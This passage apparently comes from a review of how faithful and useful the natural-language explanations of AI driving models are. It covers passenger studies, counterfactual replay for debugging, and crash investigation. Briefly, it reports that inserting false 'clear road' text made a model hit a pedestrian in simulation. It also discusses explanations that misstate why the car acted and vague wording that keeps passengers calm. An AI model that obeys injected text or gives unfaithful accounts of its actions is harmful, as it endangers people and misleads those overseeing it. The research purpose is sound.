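A further round of training made the VLM's facts about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, but the gain over using no check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Facts can become more accurate on average without improving in the few frames where they change the driving.

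Giving the same facts to the two learned components didn't help them. The path ranker did use the facts, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames, but its chosen paths satisfied the fact sheet only about half the time. The text clearly influenced the driving, but the ranker often didn't follow its meaning. Jain and colleagues caution that both components were weak, scoring below the unmodified planner, and that a better design might use the facts more effectively.

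#### Stopping earlier

They also built a stronger system around Drive-JEPA, with a better path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent. Neither uses the facts, and together they raised the navhard score to 51.8. The facts then entered only as a limit on how far the car may travel:

distance = min(planned distance, free distance + 3 m)

This raised the score by 0.3 points on navhard, which is within the noise, and lowered it by 2.0 on navtest, a larger set of mostly ordinary scenes. On navtest, the limit added 3.7 points in scenes where the original planner had failed and lost 2.1 in the rest. But in the scenes where the planner had failed, facts from another scene worked about as well as the right ones, so stopping earlier seems to have helped there whether or not the stated reason was true.

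### If the text steers, so do its mistakes

Even after training with Pinocchio, the planner produced scene descriptions that Gemini judged to be inconsistent with the image 30.8% of the time. If the planner were faithful in the strict sense, its later steps would get all their information about the road from its descriptions. The real planner can also use the images directly, which makes its text a less complete explanation but probably makes the car safer. Text that only partly controls the driving can still be dangerous, since Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian in seven of eight trials when researchers inserted text describing a clear road.

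Jain and colleagues' distance limit reduces this danger by letting the text shorten a path but never extend it. If the VLM misses a pedestrian, the planner keeps its original path, whereas an invented pedestrian makes the car stop too early. Stopping early is usually the safer mistake, but it can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that keeps hallucinating obstacles may never reach its destination. The version that removes whole paths is riskier, because the path the planner chooses instead could swerve or go further. Jain and colleagues tested both versions only in simulation, using one planner and facts the VLM had produced offline.

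Another option is to check the text before the planner uses it. Yuan and colleagues suggest verifying and correcting it in real time, but they tested neither step. For example, a separate object detector could confirm that a pedestrian exists. It would be less useful for confirming that the road is clear, because it might miss the same pedestrian the language model missed, just as several captioning models can share an error.

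Foutter and colleagues also cite robotics work in which the system discards candidate actions that don't match its written plan. This ties actions more closely to the text, but without verification the system would also discard the safe action whenever the plan is based on a hallucination.

Developers could instead train a planner on some deliberately false reasons and reward it for following the images when the two conflict. Qwen-Drive's reinforcement learning may already encourage this. To find out whether it protects the car, someone would need to insert false reasons into the trained model and measure the result.

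If a planner learned to reject false reasons, its faithfulness would be harder to measure, because it would appear to ignore its text. Researchers would need to use scenes with two safe options, such as waiting behind a stopped van or passing it, and test whether changing the stated reason changes the car's choice.

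## Deciding what an explanation may be used for

An explanation can be good enough for one reader and misleading for another, because passengers, engineers and crash investigators need different things from it. A passenger can check the text only against the view through the window, while an engineer can rerun the scene. An investigator has to reach a conclusion they can defend when someone disputes it.

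### Informing a passenger

A passenger who can't take control mainly wants to know what the car is about to do and whether it has detected the hazard they are worried about. The explanation has to describe the scene correctly, match the manoeuvre and arrive in time. All 20 people who answered Atakishiyev and colleagues' questionnaire wanted the explanation before the manoeuvre. Whether the car is slowing for the pedestrian or for the brake lights ahead matters less at that moment, but it matters more if the passenger uses the explanation to judge how the car will cope next time.

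*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the experiments on wrong explanations. In this online study, 232 people in the United States watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions, with the same correct driving but different explanations. In one scenario, the car brakes for a pedestrian. Participants were told this in the accurate version, but in the second they were told that the car was braking for a cyclist, and in the third that it was merging right for a cyclist.

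| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants also chose between relying on the car and taking control themselves. They chose the car in about 37% of cases when the explanation was accurate, 24% when the reason was wrong and 16% when both the description and the reason were wrong. If acting on a wrong description would have caused a crash, confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points.

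The fall in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, since the driving never changed. But the loss of confidence may be reasonable if the text and the trajectory come from the same network, because describing a pedestrian as a cyclist may then be a sign of faulty perception. If a separate model wrote the text, as with LINGO-1, the error is only weak evidence about the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and driving systems, but warn that these could mislead passengers when the systems are connected.

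Participants' general trust in autonomous vehicles did not change significantly after they watched the videos, but they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. The effect on individual ratings may be larger in this study than on a real journey, because participants saw the same drive with different explanations, which made the errors hard to miss. Many participants were students, and their average age was 23.6.

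#### Repeated errors and vague wording

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. The car drove safely on all three. On one ride, one of 22 specific explanations was wrong. On another, 12 of 24 were wrong, for example calling a pedestrian a cyclist. On the third, the explanations were too vague to reveal such errors because they called every cyclist and car a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign".

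| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Participants felt more anxious and less safe on the ride with frequent errors than on the ride with a single error, but their wish to take over did not differ significantly between the two. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made participants feel less safe, but the results show no significant difference between the ride with vague explanations and either of the others.

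Vague wording kept people about as calm as specific wording that was mostly correct. That makes vague wording attractive to a company that wants calm passengers, but a passenger who hears "stopping because of the traffic sign" can't tell whether the car has recognised a red light.

#### When people have to take over

A wrong explanation can do more direct harm in a car whose driver must take control when the automation reaches its limits. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested 30 drivers in a simulator with a talking robot on board. The robot gave half the drivers only accurate information, while a third of the information it gave the others was wrong.

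The two groups reported similar trust in the system, but drivers with the less accurate robot took over more slowly. They also ignored more takeover requests when the robot gave its reasons only on demand. The evidence for this second result is weak, because drivers ignored only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment. The slower takeovers are more worrying, because a driver who has heard several false statements may lose time checking a true warning. A trust questionnaire would not reveal this problem.

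#### Misplaced trust

Explanations can also make bad driving look acceptable. In *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025), 34 people watched eight clips on a monitor, all from real drives with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. In four of them, the car did something wrong, such as turning left into oncoming traffic. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated the car's behaviour in these four clips at −0.14 on average without an explanation and 0.56 with one.

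This is weak evidence. Each clip seems to have appeared only with an explanation or only without one, so differences between the clips could explain the result. One of the paper's averages also lies outside the rating scale.

In a study outside driving, *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found that reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A car that explains it is stopping for a pedestrian could likewise add that she has her back to the road and may not cross, but a passenger has little time to weigh two arguments at a crosswalk.

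These results are consistent if people lose trust over errors they can see but accept plausible text they can't check. In the driving experiments by Kaufman and colleagues and by Omeiza and colleagues, the wrong explanations contradicted the visible scene. Neither experiment tested what happens when passengers are told that the car responded to a pedestrian who is really there, when it was responding to the vehicle ahead. Passengers would probably accept that explanation and continue to trust the car, but nobody has shown this. None of these experiments put people in a real car on a real road.

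#### The voice in the dashboard

A talking assistant makes it harder to judge where an explanation comes from. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, argues that such agents are usually separate from the driving system and may answer "why" questions without access to the real reasons, even though their design suggests that they are the car itself. The same assistant may also give directions, describe hazards and help with the controls. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the possibility that people who trust the assistant's advice will come to rely more on the automated driving too.

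Hardin notes that nobody has studied how passengers react when they learn that the agent and the driving system are separate. He proposes an experiment that varies how closely the agent is connected to the driving system and tells some participants the truth during the ride. Those passengers could become appropriately cautious, or they could feel betrayed and ignore the agent altogether.

Connecting the agent to the planner would create another risk if the agent could also send instructions to the planner. In Hardin's example, a passenger complains that the car is too careful and the agent makes it drive more aggressively. A safer option would be a one-way connection that lets the agent read the planned trajectory and announce the next manoeuvre. The agent could then truthfully report that the car is about to stop, without guessing why.

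### Debugging: treating the text as a hypothesis

An explanation can be useful to an engineer even if it is false, as long as it is specific enough to test. "Slowing for a pedestrian on the crosswalk" implies that the car would have travelled further if the pedestrian had not been there. "Proceeding with care" gives the engineer almost nothing to test, even if it is true.

The test is a replay of the recorded scene with the pedestrian removed. At the crosswalk, the engineer would proceed as follows:

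1. Rerun the recording unchanged, with the same model version and random seed. The trajectory should match the original.
2. Start the test from a moment before the car began to slow. Later ego data already contain the slowing, and the planner may simply continue it.
3. Remove the pedestrian and her shadow from every camera frame the model receives, and leave everything else alone.
4. As a control, remove something irrelevant of similar size, such as a litter bin. If the plan moves about as far, the image editing may be responsible.
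5. Remove the vehicle ahead, first alone and then together with the pedestrian.

Suppose the unedited plan covers 10 metres in four seconds and stops short of the crosswalk, as in the recorded drive. Removing the litter bin changes this by 0.2 metres. The other edits could then produce any of these patterns:

| Pedestrian removed | Vehicle removed | Both removed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
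| 19 m | 10 m | 19 m | The pedestrian made the car stop |
| 10 m | 19 m | 19 m | The vehicle made it stop, and the text names the wrong cause |
| 10 m | 10 m | 19 m | Either was enough on its own |
| 19 m | 19 m | 19 m | The car stopped only because both were there |
| 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | Something else made it stop, such as the crosswalk markings or the ego data |

If removing the pedestrian from the images changes the plan far more than the control does, her presence contributed to the stop in this scene. This result doesn't show that the sentence about her also contributed, or that the model will stop for other pedestrians. The engineer would have to test the sentence's effect by editing the text.

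If removing only the pedestrian leaves the plan unchanged, she was not necessary for the stop. The model may still have detected her, because the second and third rows give the same result for this edit. An engineer who made only this edit could mistakenly report a dangerous failure to respond to pedestrians when the car had two sufficient reasons to stop.

If the vehicle ahead also braked for the pedestrian, removing her from the scene but leaving that vehicle's brake lights on tests whether the planner responded to her directly. To test whether the self-driving car would have slowed if she had never been there, the engineer must also let the vehicle ahead drive on. The first test is better for finding a fault in the planner, but the second is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether the pedestrian caused the stop.

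Each of these tests compares single plans. To find out whether the car would have crossed, the engineer has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the model keep driving. The simulated images may differ enough from the recording to change the model's behaviour, so the engineer has to run the unedited scene in the simulator first.

Asking the model follow-up questions can produce more predictions to test. Atakishiyev and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the model also answers such questions correctly, as theirs did in three of four driving scenes. But if the model claims that the car would have continued had the pedestrian not been there, only replaying the scene without the pedestrian can test that claim.

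If the engineer tests a false explanation, it does little harm beyond a wasted replay. If nobody tests it, the team may collect thousands of extra pedestrian scenes when the fault lies in how the planner responds to brake lights. False explanations can also drive users away from the tool. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study of software test explanations, a single hallucinated explanation led to markedly lower ratings. Participants were open to using generated explanations, but wanted them to support engineers' reasoning, not replace it.

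### Accounting for a crash

Crash investigation demands the most. The text should come from the system that drove the car, from before the manoeuvre, with a timestamp and no later changes. It also has to be accurate, and if anyone cites it as the cause of the crash, it has to be faithful. Other records can test most of what it claims:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Camera and other sensor data | Whether the pedestrian was visible, and from when |
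| Object detections, if the system stores any | Whether the perception software registered her |
| Planned trajectory | Whether the plan included slowing down |
| Control commands | Whether the software called for braking |
| Measured speed and brake pressure | Whether the car carried out the command |

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian, and the stored text is "Slowing for a pedestrian on the crosswalk." If the plan and the commands also include braking but the brake pressure never rises, the investigator should look at the brakes. If the plan keeps the speed constant, the text does not match the trajectory, and the fault is probably in the driving model.

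An explanation that mentions the pedestrian doesn't show that the planner took her into account and drove on anyway. In a system like OmniDrive, the planner doesn't receive the text, so the pedestrian may have affected the text without affecting the plan. Text stating that the road was clear is equally poor evidence that the planner didn't take her into account. The text is another output of the system under investigation, and an investigator shouldn't assume that it accurately describes how the planner made its decision.

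In an investigation, a false explanation can do serious harm by shifting blame. Images can be used to check a claim that a pedestrian stepped out suddenly. But if the explanation attributes a swerve to her when the planner was reacting to another vehicle, the images will show both and won't establish which one caused the swerve. To find out, the investigator has to replay the decision using the original sensor data, ego data, model version and random seed, which makes these records more valuable than the explanation.

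#### What developers and researchers claim

NVIDIA says its Alpamayo models offer "interpretable reasoning", but that doesn't establish that the text they produce is reliable evidence of what caused a manoeuvre. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose storing a record of actions and explanations for investigators. This record could show what text the system produced and when, but it would settle liability only if someone had first shown that the text reflects the planner's decisions.

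Omeiza and colleagues also connect explanations with legal duties, citing Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. That article governs how organisations inform people about the use of their personal data and doesn't require a car to give a reason for braking.

#### What the rules require cars to record

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping on motorways, is more specific. It requires the car to record events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver braking to override the system. These reasons cover who was in control but don't include why the software chose a manoeuvre.

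The US federal rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, covers measurements such as speed, accelerator position and brake use just before a crash. Companies also supply a written narrative under the road safety regulator's 2021 order on crashes involving automated driving. The narrative doesn't have to include any reason the driving model generated.

None of these three rules requires the car to give a reason in natural language. Other countries' rules, or newer ones for driverless vehicles, may differ. Regulation No. 157 requires the software version at the time of each event to be identifiable, which would help with a replay. But its list of events doesn't include the camera images that a replay would also need.
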